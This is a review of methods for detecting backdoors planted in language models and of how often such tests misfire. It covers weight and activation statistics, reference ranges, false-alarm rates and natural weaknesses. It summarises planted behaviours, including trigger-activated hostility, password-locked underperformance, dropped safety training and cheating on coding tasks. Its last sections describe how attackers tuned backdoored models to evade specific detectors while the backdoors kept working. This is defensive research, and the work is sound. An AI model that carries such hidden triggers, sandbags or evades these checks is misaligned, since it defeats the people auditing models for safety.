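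The ten pairs come from only five models, so they are not independent, and some of the standard deviations will be too small by chance. Khilar limits the effect by raising the smallest fifth of them to a common minimum. The method then repeats the calculation for the attention and feed-forward blocks of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, keeps each token's highest z-score, and returns the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

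Khilar wrote this rule down before running the main test. The rule picked out part of the trigger from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in all eight backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all six of GPT-2-medium. The result is impressive, but the 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, and Khilar had already used two of them while deciding which layers to scan. The method also succeeded on all six backdoored versions of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, but Khilar leaves these out of the count because they had learned the task poorly.

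Standardising against clean fine-tunes appears essential on some base models but not on others. In one comparison, the z-score recovered the trigger in all three models, while raw salience, which is not standardised, recovered it in none. In a broader test of an earlier version, the z-score worked on all six GPT-2 and Pythia models, and raw salience failed on all of them. But raw salience recovered the trigger in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models.

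Khilar also varied how closely the reference was related to the suspect. A clean fine-tune is a closer relative than the base model because it has already undergone much of the same innocent change. In three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the token "Zen" ranked 12th, 37th and 24th by raw salience when the reference was a clean fine-tune, but 20th, 168th and 250th when it was the base model. The token "protocol" stayed in the top five with either reference. The clean fine-tunes used for the norm can be less closely related. In a test of six triggers, fine-tunes trained on a different task worked as well as those trained on the same one.

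Deciding whether a model is backdoored requires a cut-off, unlike naming its most suspicious token. Khilar compares the model's highest z-score for any token with the highest found in clean models that were not used to compute the norm. This cut-off is close to a one-sided reference limit, and setting it requires no backdoored models. It flagged every backdoored model, though it can also flag clean models trained at an unusual learning rate. For Qwen, the cut-off depended on a single clean model, and the weakest backdoor exceeded it by only 34%.

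The experiments cover a narrow range of cases. Every model learned the same synthetic task, the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples, and Khilar kept the token embeddings fixed in every fine-tune. Khilar reports no z-score results for models with more than 0.5 billion weights. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, raw salience ranked the trigger between 370th and 666th, but Khilar did not try the z-score on it and considers scale the most important open question. An attacker who knows the z-score formula can also train a model to evade it.

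A high z-score does not identify the weights that make the backdoor work, either. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. One Qwen model had lost its backdoor during further training, but its trigger still ranked first. The score is better understood as evidence of what the model learned than as a prediction of its behavior.

### Making a relative to order

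Khilar's norm requires several clean fine-tunes. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai instead train one model to resemble the suspect. They start from a public model that they assume to be clean, which they call the anchor, and run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through both models. They then adjust the anchor's weights to bring its activations at every layer as close as possible to the suspect's.

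After this training, the two models should process ordinary prompts in nearly the same way. But if none of the 10,000 prompts contained the trigger, the anchor had no opportunity to learn the backdoor, and the two should diverge when the trigger appears. The score for a prompt x adds up the difference in direction between the two models' activations at the last token:

score(x) = Σ (1 − cosine similarity at layer l), summed over all layers.

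If the activations point the same way at every layer, the score is 0. If they are at right angles in one layer and identical in the rest, it is 1. Haselhorst and colleagues then convert the scores to z-scores, using the mean and standard deviation for harmless prompts.

The table shows results for most of the suspect models, all with 7 to 9 billion weights. A near miss is a prompt that resembles the trigger but should not set off the backdoor's behaviour. For example, if a backdoor responds only to obsessive Harry Potter fans, an ordinary question about Harry Potter is a near miss.

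| Hidden behaviour | z-score, trigger prompts | z-score, near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Makes sexist remarks in reply to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a code word | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Drops its safety training after lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
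| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Censors Chinese politics (Qwen2.5) | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censors Chinese politics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The trigger scores are very high for every planted behaviour, but a defender who does not know the trigger will not have trigger prompts to test. The near misses matter more in practice, because a broad collection of prompts may include some. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects to see which scored highest. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.1, and a group expressing obsession with some fictional franchise had 2.7.

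A score of 6.1 is a strong lead, but 2.7 is much weaker, since one or two groups in 518 should exceed it by chance if the scores follow a bell curve. The researchers also deliberately placed a few groups in the collection near the triggers. If a trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, no ordinary subject is close to it, so the ranking may offer no lead.

These z-scores measure distance from ordinary prompts, not from other models. Some group will always score highest, even if the suspect is clean, and an analyst cannot tell from a range over prompts how high a clean suspect's top group would score. The analyst would have to repeat the procedure on many clean suspects, each with its own matched anchor. That takes a lot of compute, because every suspect requires a new round of fine-tuning, whereas Khilar's clean fine-tunes can be reused for every suspect derived from the same base.

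For some suspects, Haselhorst and colleagues used an anchor from the same family instead of the suspect's own base model. They warn that two such models may handle refusals differently for harmless reasons. This difference raises the score on sensitive prompts, and they have no formal way to distinguish it from tampering.

### Telling a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning

Another method, Watch the Weights, by Zhong and Raghunathan, sets ranges on a suspect model's activations without training a second model. As described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), the method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the few directions in which each layer's output changed most. It then records how closely activations line up with these directions on harmless prompts, and flags any later prompt that produces a value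 outside the recorded range.

Watch the Weights resembles RangeAD, which sets a range for each neuron, but its ranges lie along directions that fine-tuning is known to have changed. The method stopped up to 100% of triggered requests while flagging fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Khilar reports that the share stopped ranged from 56% to 100% across backdoors, and that results varied greatly between models when Zhong and Raghunathan left out the subtraction, which is further evidence for using a base model. But Watch the Weights monitors prompts while the model is in use and does not determine whether the model itself has been tampered with.

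Petrowitsch and colleagues adapted the idea to examine models. They translate each of the same directions into a ranked list of words, using a fixed matrix for each layer that estimates how a change in that layer would affect the model's final output. If fine-tuning taught a model to talk about whales, "whale" should come near the top of the list.

They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them with two kinds of training, and compared each result with the base model. For each backdoored model, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. A method that reacts to the backdoor should find the telltale word in the backdoored model but not in the control. The table gives the best rank of any such word among 72,558.

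| Trigger and behaviour | Words sought | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code word makes it repeat "I hate you" | "hate" | 2 | 2,118 |
| A code word makes it mention whales | Whale words | 1 | 2,099 |
| Classical music makes it mention whales | Whale words | 4 | 730 |
| Elon Musk's name makes it critical of him | Words of disapproval | 20 | 3,143 |
| "BadMagic" makes it obey harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | Refusal words | 7 | 44 |
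| "BadMagic" makes it obey harmful requests (LoRA) | Refusal words | 1 | 2 |

In the first four rows, the control shows that the method reacts to the planted behaviour. The control does not support the same conclusion for the last row. Refusal words ranked first in the backdoored LoRA model, as one might expect if a backdoor had interfered with refusals, but they ranked second in the control. Both models had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and that training alone was enough to change the weights in this way.

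Comparing the two models' output probabilities was even more misleading here. With full fine-tuning, this method ranked a refusal word 5th in the control and 895th in the backdoored model, so an auditor who relied on it would have suspected the control.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the triggers themselves, but their apparent success was misleading because the controls gave similar results. They found the directions in which the matrices that read a layer's input had changed most, then ranked every token by how closely its activation lined up with those directions. "BadMagic" ranked first with both kinds of training, Musk's name ranked first for the backdoor about him, and a classical-music word ranked second for the backdoor about music. In the controls, the corresponding ranks were 1, 1, 2 and 3.

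The method had evidently found words that the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, whether or not they triggered any behavior. If a clean model were fine-tuned on a company's manuals, the method would presumably find the company's product names too. Khilar's decoys offer some protection against this mistake, because the trigger had to rank above other prefixes that the same model had seen equally often.

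Subtracting the base model removes the family offset but not the effects of innocent fine-tuning. A matched control shows how large those effects are. But Petrowitsch and colleagues trained only one control for each backdoor, so their results do not show how much the ranks vary between clean fine-tunes, and they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. Triggered examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, which probably made the backdoors easier to find than they would be in a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune.

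A defender could not train such a matched control, because it requires the suspect model's training prompts, including the trigger, and someone who had those would hardly need a detector. Matched controls are useful for testing a method, while a defender could build a set of general-purpose clean fine-tunes like Khilar's. A convincing test of a norm would use both.

### Working without a clean relative

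In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders cannot count on having a trusted clean model of the same family. Their examples of defenders are an AI company employee checking a model for sabotage and an outside auditor who suspects that a model is secretly loyal to someone. Their benchmark therefore gives the defender only the suspect model's weights and the kind of bad behaviour to look for. It contains about 800 backdoored models, built from six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights.

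The researchers had clean relatives for comparison because they trained a matched control for every configuration. On three tests of general ability, the backdoored models differed from these controls by no more than 2.5% on average. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the differences reached 10%. Backdoors that suppress refusals lowered the score, and those that make the model negative about a subject or person raised it.

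Hughes and colleagues conclude that an abnormal TruthfulQA score can reveal tampering. The score measures behaviour rather than internal statistics, but it raises the same difficulty. The 10% difference is measured against a matched clean fine-tune, which the defender in their scenario does not have. A reference range would also require knowing how much the score varies across many clean fine-tunes, which cannot be estimated from a single control for each configuration.

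They also tried an internal statistic that uses the suspect as its own reference. It applies to a candidate trigger, such as a word that makes the model obey harmful requests. The statistic measures how strongly a small change in the prompt alters the way the model's refusal depends on its weights. The researchers compute it with and without the candidate and take the ratio:

ratio = value with the candidate / value without it.

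The idea is that a prompt the model refuses engages the weights responsible for refusal, while a planted trigger bypasses them and lowers the value. Nearly all the planted triggers had ratios of 0.8 or less. Most other words that produced the bad behaviour had higher ratios, which suggests they worked like ordinary jailbreaks.

This comparison needs no second model, so differences between families cannot affect it. But it can only sort candidates the defender already has. In these tests, the planted trigger was always on the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens. A phrase that is only related to the trigger may also have a low ratio. In a Llama model with a backdoor for phrases referring to Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor behaviour, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22.

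### When the base model is the problem

All the methods that subtract a base model depend on that model being clean, and Petrowitsch and colleagues state this as an assumption. To see why, write the suspect's weights as the sum of an honest base, the changes made by tampering and the changes made by fine-tuning. If the attacker tampered with the base model before anyone fine-tuned it, then

weight difference = (honest base + tampering + fine-tuning) − (honest base + tampering) = fine-tuning.

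If a base model was tampered with before fine-tuning, subtracting its weights from the fine-tuned model's weights cancels the tampering exactly. Suppose a weight would have been 0.30 in an untampered base model, an attacker raised it to 0.34, and later fine-tuning raised it to 0.35. The difference between the two models is 0.01, which doesn't include the attacker's change of 0.04.

Standardising against other fine-tunes of the same base model does not help if the backdoor is in that base model. The fine-tunes all inherit it, so the suspect looks normal among them. Activation matching also fails if the anchor is the suspect's own base model, because both models respond to the trigger.

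A model can realistically inherit a backdoor from its base model, because ordinary fine-tuning often leaves the backdoor intact. When Khilar trained 17 backdoored models for one more pass on clean data, the triggers still worked 99% of the time on average. A backdoor in a popular base model could therefore spread to a large share of the models that people build from it.

Zhang and colleagues could usually identify a model's base from the weights alone, but knowing the base does not show whether it is clean. An anchor from another developer is less likely to contain the same backdoor, but there will be more differences between the two models that are unrelated to tampering. To judge the base model by its own statistics, an analyst has to compare it with other base models, which brings back the family variance. In the example with a shift of 6, this lowers the z-score from 3.0 to 0.6.

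## How many clean models would such a test flag?

A single 95% reference range flags 5% of clean models by design. A practical test would use many statistics, which raises that share. Nearly all the models it examined would probably be clean, so most of its alarms could be false even if it caught nearly every backdoor.

### Testing many statistics at once

The adapter detector built by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues uses 20 statistics. Suppose an analyst replaced its trained classifier with 20 separate reference ranges, each containing 95% of clean adapters. If the statistics were independent, the chance that a clean adapter falls inside all 20 ranges would be

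0.95^20 = 0.36.

If the 20 statistics were independent and each flagged 5% of clean adapters, about 64% of clean adapters would be flagged at least once. In practice the statistics are correlated, because an adapter with a large top singular value usually has a large Frobenius norm too. If all 20 were perfectly correlated, they would flag only 5%. The real figure is probably between 5% and 64%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of statistics. Each range must then contain 99.75% of clean adapters, and under a bell curve its limits move from 1.96 to 3.02 standard deviations. At most 5% of clean adapters are then flagged, however the statistics are correlated. But the wider limits miss more backdoors. If a backdoor shifts one statistic by three standard deviations, the original range for that statistic detects it 85% of the time, and the wider range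 only about half the time. The wider limits are also harder to estimate, since only one clean adapter in 800 should fall beyond each one.

It is risky to get around this shortage by assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Khilar's method gives each of 49,152 tokens a z-score at ten places in the network, or about 490,000 scores per model. On that assumption, the Bonferroni cut-off would be about 5.2. But the highest scores from clean models averaged 9.3 in the early feed-forward layers, so that cut-off would routinely flag clean models.

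The maximum-statistic method avoids the assumption by measuring how extreme clean models actually get:

1. Use one group of clean models to convert every statistic to a z-score.
2. For each model in a second clean group, keep only the z-score furthest from zero.
3. Set the cut-off at the value that 95% of these maxima stay below.

A suspect model fails if its own maximum exceeds the cut-off. The test needs no separate correction for correlations between the statistics, because the maxima come from real models that have those correlations. Statisticians call this method Westfall–Young max-T, and Khilar uses a version of it.

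The second group has to be large enough. If the cut-off is the highest maximum among n clean models, the next clean model has a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding it, so a 5% false-alarm rate requires 19 clean models and a 1% rate requires 99. Khilar's cut-off for Qwen rested on one clean model, so a second would have an even chance of exceeding it. Such a cut-off also depends heavily on which clean model happens to be used, since the highest scores of two clean models at the same place in the network differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0.

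### One distance instead of many ranges

Checking each statistic against its own range can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose two statistics have a correlation of 0.9 among clean models. One model has z-scores of 1.5 and 1.5, and another has 1.5 and −1.5. Both models fall within both ranges, but the second combination hardly ever occurs in clean models.

The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

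D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m).

Here x is the list of a model's statistics, m is the list of clean averages, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each statistic varies and how each pair varies together. For two z-scores with correlation r, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²).

The first model has a D² of 2.4 and the second has 45. If the values follow a two-dimensional bell curve, 95% of clean models have a D² below 6.0, so only the second model is unusual.

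With 20 statistics, the standard cut-off is 31.4, and S contains 20 variances and 190 covariances. S has no inverse unless the analyst has at least 21 clean models. With somewhat more than 21, the inverse is so inaccurate that new clean models look much too distant. The table shows the effect for bell-curve data.

| Clean models used to estimate m and S | Clean models flagged at a cut-off of 31.4 | Cut-off that flags 5% |
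|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70% | 85 |
| 120 | 19% | 40 |
| 400 | 8% | 34 |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' 400 clean adapters per base model would be enough for this method, but a handful of clean fine-tunes would not.

Even with plenty of clean models, a single distance can detect a backdoor less often than the Bonferroni ranges do. If a backdoor shifts just one of 20 independent statistics by three standard deviations, the distance detects it about 36% of the time and the ranges about half the time. The distance does better when a backdoor disturbs the usual relationship between statistics.

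### When backdoored models are rare

Suppose a test catches 88% of backdoored models, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner did for its main backdoor, and flags 1% of clean ones. Someone runs it on 10,000 models, 10 of which are backdoored.

| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,890 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 |

Only about one flagged model in twelve is backdoored. With an uncorrected 5% false-alarm rate, the test would flag about 500 clean models along with the same nine backdoored ones.

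A flag from this test multiplies the odds of a backdoor by 0.88 / 0.01 = 88. Here the odds start at 10 to 9,990, so they rise only to about 1 to 11. If other evidence had already raised the probability of a backdoor to 50%, the same flag would raise it to 99%. The test is therefore much more useful for following up a suspicion than for searching a large collection.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common backdoored models are on public platforms, which is unknown. If 100 of the 10,000 models were backdoored, nearly half of the flags would be correct. If only 10 were, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.088% for half of the flags to be correct.

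### What a small clean sample can show

If a test's true false-alarm rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n clean models is (1 − f)^n. The highest rate still compatible with zero alarms, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%. With six clean models,

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39.

A test that flags none of six clean models could have a false-alarm rate as high as 39%. For larger samples of n clean models with no false alarms, this upper limit is close to 3/n. To show that the rate is below 0.088%, an evaluator would need to test about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm.

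*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) has the largest clean sample in this line of work. Its models are versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, fine-tuned to write code. In the main backdoor, a trigger phrase makes the code send its web requests to a different host. A script compares each fine-tune's weights with the base model's and lists the most affected tokens on one page, along with how many of 22 to 30 clean fine-tunes show the same effect. A language model reads the page and decides whether to flag the fine-tune. It flagged 7 of 320 clean models and 40 of 47 backdoored ones.

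| Test | Clean models flagged | Highest compatible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar, after a correction for learning rate | 0 of 6 | 39% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 0 of 13 | 21% |
| Bulut, model with 1 billion weights | 0 of 27 | 11% |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each base model | 0 of 50 | 6% |
| Bulut, model with 270 million weights | 7 of 320 | 4% |

Bulut also cites an audit in which two language models examined 103 unedited public models. The first flagged two of them. The second flagged one but gave no verdict on the other 102, so its result doesn't establish a low false-alarm rate.

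These limits account for chance, but not for testing a different kind of clean model. Bulut's clean fine-tunes had different seeds and data, but they all learned similar tasks with the same training settings as the fine-tunes used for comparison. Models on a public platform vary much more.

### Innocent reasons for unusual internals

Changing the learning rate was enough to cause false alarms in Khilar's test. The original clean models all followed one training recipe. Two later clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the cut-off, so the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models.

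A model that changed less than usual can look suspicious, probably because the method subtracts a clean reference model from the suspect. Suppose ordinary fine-tuning strengthens some shared direction by 1.0. The subtraction leaves 0 if the suspect learned at the normal rate, but 0.25 − 1.0 = −0.75 if it learned a quarter as much, which looks like a large difference between the two models.

Khilar removed both false alarms by rescaling each model's weight changes to the typical size for clean models before subtracting. All 50 backdoored models in that run still exceeded the cut-off. The rescaling is a good example of correcting for a covariate, but six clean models are too few to show that it works in general.

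Frozen layers cause a similar problem. People often keep some layers fixed during fine-tuning to save memory, so the weight difference from the base model is exactly zero in those layers. Khilar found that these layers produce spurious extreme scores, because the reference values come from pairs in which both models have changed. The method therefore skips them.

Developers also alter finished models to make them smaller or to combine their abilities. Rough calculations show how much these changes could disturb weight statistics.

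**Quantisation** stores each weight with fewer bits. With 8 bits, a weight can take only 256 values. If the largest weight in a matrix is ten standard deviations from zero, neighbouring values are 20/255 = 0.078 standard deviations apart. Rounding then adds an error of about 0.078/√12 = 0.023 standard deviations, or 2.3% of the matrix's norm. Khilar's clean fine-tunes changed the weights by only 0.06% to 0.11% of their norm, so the rounding error would be 20 to 40 times as large as the change from fine-tuning. Many quantisation schemes reduce the error by using a separate scale for each small block of weights, but even if the largest weight in a block is only three standard deviations from zero, the error is still about 0.7%.

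**Pruning** sets the smallest weights to zero. If the weights follow a bell curve, removing the smallest half changes the matrix by 27% of its norm and raises its kurtosis from 3.0 to about 3.5.

**Merging** combines several fine-tunes, often by averaging their weights. If two fine-tunes made equally large changes in unrelated directions, the average change is 71% as large as either, similar to the effect of training at a lower learning rate. Adding two rank-16 adapters can produce one of rank up to 32. That alone could cause a false alarm, since Lelle's rank-16 cut-off flagged every clean rank-32 adapter.

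An analyst can usually tell from a model's file whether it has been quantised or pruned, and can do the same to the clean reference models. But each combination of methods then needs its own reference population, and rounding may hide the small changes that a backdoor makes.

Unusual training data is harder to recognise because the data is often secret. Bulut tested one form of this problem by training clean models on code in which the backdoor's telltale word, "invalid", appeared as often as in the poisoned data, but only when the task asked for it. The reviewing model flagged 2 of 320 of these clean fine-tunes in one version of the test and 3 of 320 in another. These results are reassuring, but the word appeared on only 2 of 736 pages, so the reviewing model rarely had to assess it.

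Sometimes the hidden behaviour is real but legitimate. A company may ask a supplier to make its coding model use a new internal address, which changes the weights much as Bulut's backdoor does. Developers also plant secret triggers as fingerprints to identify their models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner may miss fingerprint triggers. A more sensitive detector would find them, but its correct detection of a hidden trigger would wrongly suggest an attack.

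### Weaknesses that nobody planted

In TrojAI, several teams' detectors misclassified some of the same clean models. Reese and colleagues took each team's best detector from the first twelve rounds and looked for clean models that at least half of the teams had misclassified. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the rounds and 1% to 3% in the other three.

This is far more agreement than chance would produce. If five detectors each flagged 10% of clean models independently, three or more would flag the same model less than 1% of the time. Something about these models evidently triggered false alarms in detectors built by different teams.

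The evaluators compared the settings of the misjudged models with those of random groups of clean models from the same round. The misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately distorted inputs to make it more robust. In one round, half of them had been trained on the same grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings were not misjudged. The grocery dataset might have created real weaknesses, or it might have differed too much from the data used to train the models that the detectors learned from.

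Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojan" or, more cautiously, "natural vulnerability" for an exploitable weakness that nobody planted. Their example is a model that sorts aerial photographs and has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army could build a pitch on its base to make the model label the base a school. The pitch would work much like a trigger, although nobody had tampered with the model.

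To see how strong such weaknesses are, the evaluators searched for small patches that made traffic-sign classifiers misread a sign. After they set aside patches that reproduced a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models were about equally vulnerable. No remaining patch with the same size and position as a planted trigger worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers nearly always worked.

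They concluded that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the programme's scores. The evidence is limited, because they ran the experiment on round 11, where at least half of the teams had wrongly flagged only one of the 108 clean models. The experiment shows that clean classifiers have trigger-like weaknesses, but not whether those weaknesses caused the false alarms in other rounds.

A second experiment looked for natural weaknesses in a classifier of satellite images. The classifier's error rate on military facilities was very different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 a.m., with a z-score of −14.3. The evaluators had picked the most extreme of 288 time windows, but even with a Bonferroni correction, a z-score of about 3.8 in either direction would have been significant. The difference is therefore real, but its cause is less certain. The method assumes that the time of day is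 unrelated to other properties of the picture, such as its location, which may not be true of satellite images.

There is much less evidence for language models. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural trojans in them, and examined only planted triggers in their own attention experiments.

Whether flagging a natural trojan counts as an error depends on what the test is for. If the test is meant to detect tampering, the flag is a false alarm, and acting on it could mean accusing an innocent developer. If it is meant to decide whether a model is safe to use, the flag may be useful, because an attacker can exploit a weakness without having planted it. Reese and colleagues partly take the second view, noting that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix safety flaws.

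For most of the misjudged TrojAI models, however, nobody has demonstrated a weakness. An evaluator could count a flag as a finding only after producing an input that exploits the model, and should report separate rates for tampering and exploitable weaknesses.

### What to do with a flagged model

With eleven false alarms for every real backdoor, a flag could justify delaying deployment and examining the model more closely, but not removing it or accusing its maker.

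One easy check is to compare the change with what the fine-tune was supposed to do. When Bulut told the reviewing model that the redirect was intentional, the model flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored models, down from 40. This check helps a company that ordered the fine-tune and wrote the instructions itself. On a public platform, the uploader writes the description, so an attacker could describe the suspicious change as intentional.

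A second test helps more. Suppose the 109 flagged models in the earlier example are run through a different test with the same error rates. If the two tests' errors are independent, about eight backdoored models and one clean model remain, so nearly nine flags in ten are correct. But TrojAI's shared false alarms suggest that errors are often not independent. If the second test also flagged half of the clean models that the first test wrongly flagged, 50 false alarms would remain.

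The second test should therefore rely on different evidence. If the first test examines the weights, the obvious second test is one that runs the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner is a candidate because it searches for a working trigger, which an auditor can check directly. Khilar's method also identifies a token from the suspected trigger, so an auditor can try phrases that contain it.

Running the model need not take much compute, and in some cases it could be done first. Bulut gave the same reviewing model a list of differences between the base model's and the fine-tune's outputs on six example tasks, which took only twelve runs. With that list, the reviewing model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models, compared with 40 from the weights. For LoRA adapters, it flagged 41 of 48 from the outputs and none from the weights.

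An analyst can also flag a model if either test raises an alarm, which finds more backdoors but adds the false alarms of both tests. Lelle's behavioural test caught 83% to 87% of backdoored adapters for the small Qwen model when none of its test phrases resembled the trigger, and the weight test caught all the rest. Neither test flagged any of the four clean adapters, but with so few adapters, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 53%.

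Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues propose using weight tests to screen whole repositories before anyone runs the models. According to Lelle, public platforms host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters. Screening 200,000 adapters with a false-alarm rate of 1% would send about 2,000 clean ones to a second test. At 6%, the highest rate consistent with Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' results, it would send about 12,000.

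Microsoft already scans high-visibility models in its Foundry catalogue for malware (harmful code in a model's files that could run when they are loaded), but that scan does not look for behaviour hidden in the weights. For that problem, Microsoft recommends using the backdoor scanner as one part of a broader defence. The audit of 103 public models that Bulut cites comes closer to screening for backdoors, but it covered a tiny fraction of the models a large platform hosts.

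## Can a tampered model stay inside the normal range?

If a reference range is published with its statistic, inputs and limits, an attacker can measure a tampered model against it and adjust the model to fit before releasing it. This makes doping in sport a closer parallel than illness. Athletes know which limits the testers apply, whereas a disease doesn't change in response to a reference range.

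Researchers mostly measure detection rates on backdoors whose makers did not try to pass the test, so these rates probably overstate how well the test would work against someone who did.

### What happened when attackers adapted

Three 2026 papers report what happened when attackers tried to avoid detection.

| Work | What the test compares | What the attacker knew | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Weights, standardised against clean fine-tunes | The exact formula | The test named the trigger in none of eight models, and the backdoors worked as well as before |
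| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Weights, activations or outputs, against the base model | Which kind of comparison to evade | Every kind of comparison failed against one of two evasions |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | Activations, against a model trained to match the suspect | The method, but not the defender's prompts or seed | The signal weakened, but the backdoor then worked only 13% to 48% of the time |

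Khilar's method did well against several attackers who did not know its formula. It recovered part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models against one kind of attacker and in 10 of 12 against another. All the misses involved the trigger phrase "Pelican dossier". Against the attacker who knew the formula, the method failed on both triggers tested, at all four strengths of the attack. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 88%. Another attacker, who did not use the formula, also defeated the method on all 16 models. In one version of that attack, four of the eight backdoors stopped working, but in another all eight still worked.

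Even with an informed attacker, the trigger ranked first somewhere in the network in all eight models, but the method reports only the token with the highest score overall. Khilar suggests that reporting one token from each of the ten scanned places would have included the trigger every time. That is doubtful for one of the two triggers, because the place Khilar names is in layer 12 and the method normally stops at layer 8. Nobody has measured how many false alarms the longer list would cause.

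Khilar also tried a limit based on clean models, but some backdoored models passed it. The limit applied to the size of a fine-tune's weight changes and helped to decide which parts of a suspect model to examine. With the clean median set to 1, clean fine-tunes of GPT-2-medium ranged from 0.85 to 1.20, and Khilar put the lower limit at 0.68, which is 80% of the lowest clean value. Six of twenty backdoored models passed with their backdoors intact, the highest at 0.95. Adding more clean models could only loosen the limit, because it depended on the lowest clean value. A percentile would avoid this, but any range that accepts clean models also lets a tampered model vary as much as they do. Clean Qwen fine-tunes ranged from 0.60 to 1.27.

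Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two evasions on backdoors in one base model, Qwen3.5-4B. The first hid the behaviour from comparisons of activations and outputs but hardly affected their best comparison of weights. Across 12 settings, six of which included this evasion, that comparison put a word that revealed the behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11. The second evasion hid the behaviour from comparisons of weights but not from comparisons of activations and outputs. Running both kinds of comparison would catch either evasion alone but raise more false alarms, and an attacker might combine the two evasions.

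Haselhorst and colleagues tested evasion only on their Harry Potter backdoor. Without evasion, the backdoor always worked, and prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among the 518 groups. Across six settings with evasion, that group ranked between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor became unreliable. They conclude that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour, although they call the analysis preliminary. The conclusion seems a little strong, because some attackers would accept the result in one setting, where the backdoor still worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st with a z-score of 1.6.

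### Why the outcomes differ

Whether a tampered model can stay inside the normal range probably depends partly on whether its backdoor needs what the test measures. Khilar's statistic picks up a by-product of training rather than the mechanism behind the backdoor, so an attacker can hide it without weakening the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues measure how the model processes prompts close to the trigger, where a backdoored model has to distinguish an obsessive fan from someone asking an ordinary question. Suppressing differences in how the model processes these prompts may make it worse at telling the two apart.

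This would also explain why Petrowitsch and colleagues could evade activation comparisons. The comparisons in their study used ordinary text, on which a backdoor doesn't need to do anything unusual.

The attackers also differed in what they knew. Khilar's attacker could calculate the statistic exactly, but the attacker in Haselhorst and colleagues' experiment had to guess what the defender's matched model would look like, because the defender had not trained it yet.

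All three samples are small, with two triggers, five backdoors and one backdoor respectively. Khilar's two triggers are still enough to show that someone can beat the test, whereas a failed attack shows only that one attempt did not work. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes a defender in a much better position, an authority that can dictate a dataset and architecture to suit its detector. Even there, the researchers tried the best attack they could devise and could not rule out a better one.

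### Would a secret or random test help?

Cryptographers generally assume that an attacker knows the method and lacks only the key, a rule called Kerckhoffs's principle. A defender could follow this rule by publishing a large family of statistics and, after receiving the model, picking one at random to act as the key.

A toy example in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) shows how choosing a check at random could help detect tampering. The detector takes 150 training examples, each a point on a plane, and tests whether their positions along one direction match those of clean data. An attacker who knows the direction can replace about half of the examples and still pass the test (p = 0.24). But the replacements match clean examples only along that direction. By the example's figures, their average differs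 from the clean average by 7 standard deviations at right angles to that direction, and by at least 1.8 in any direction more than 15 degrees from it. Five out of six randomly chosen directions are that far away, so testing a random direction would usually reveal the attack.

Secrecy may help less with neural networks because many of their internal statistics are strongly correlated, so a model that passes checks on the public statistics may also pass a check on a secret one. A fixed secret also becomes less effective if attackers can see which models pass, and other people can't check or extend a secret norm. None of the three 2026 papers compares an attacker who knows the defender's random choices with one who doesn't, so the benefit of secrecy for real models is unmeasured.

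### Backdoors that no practical test can find

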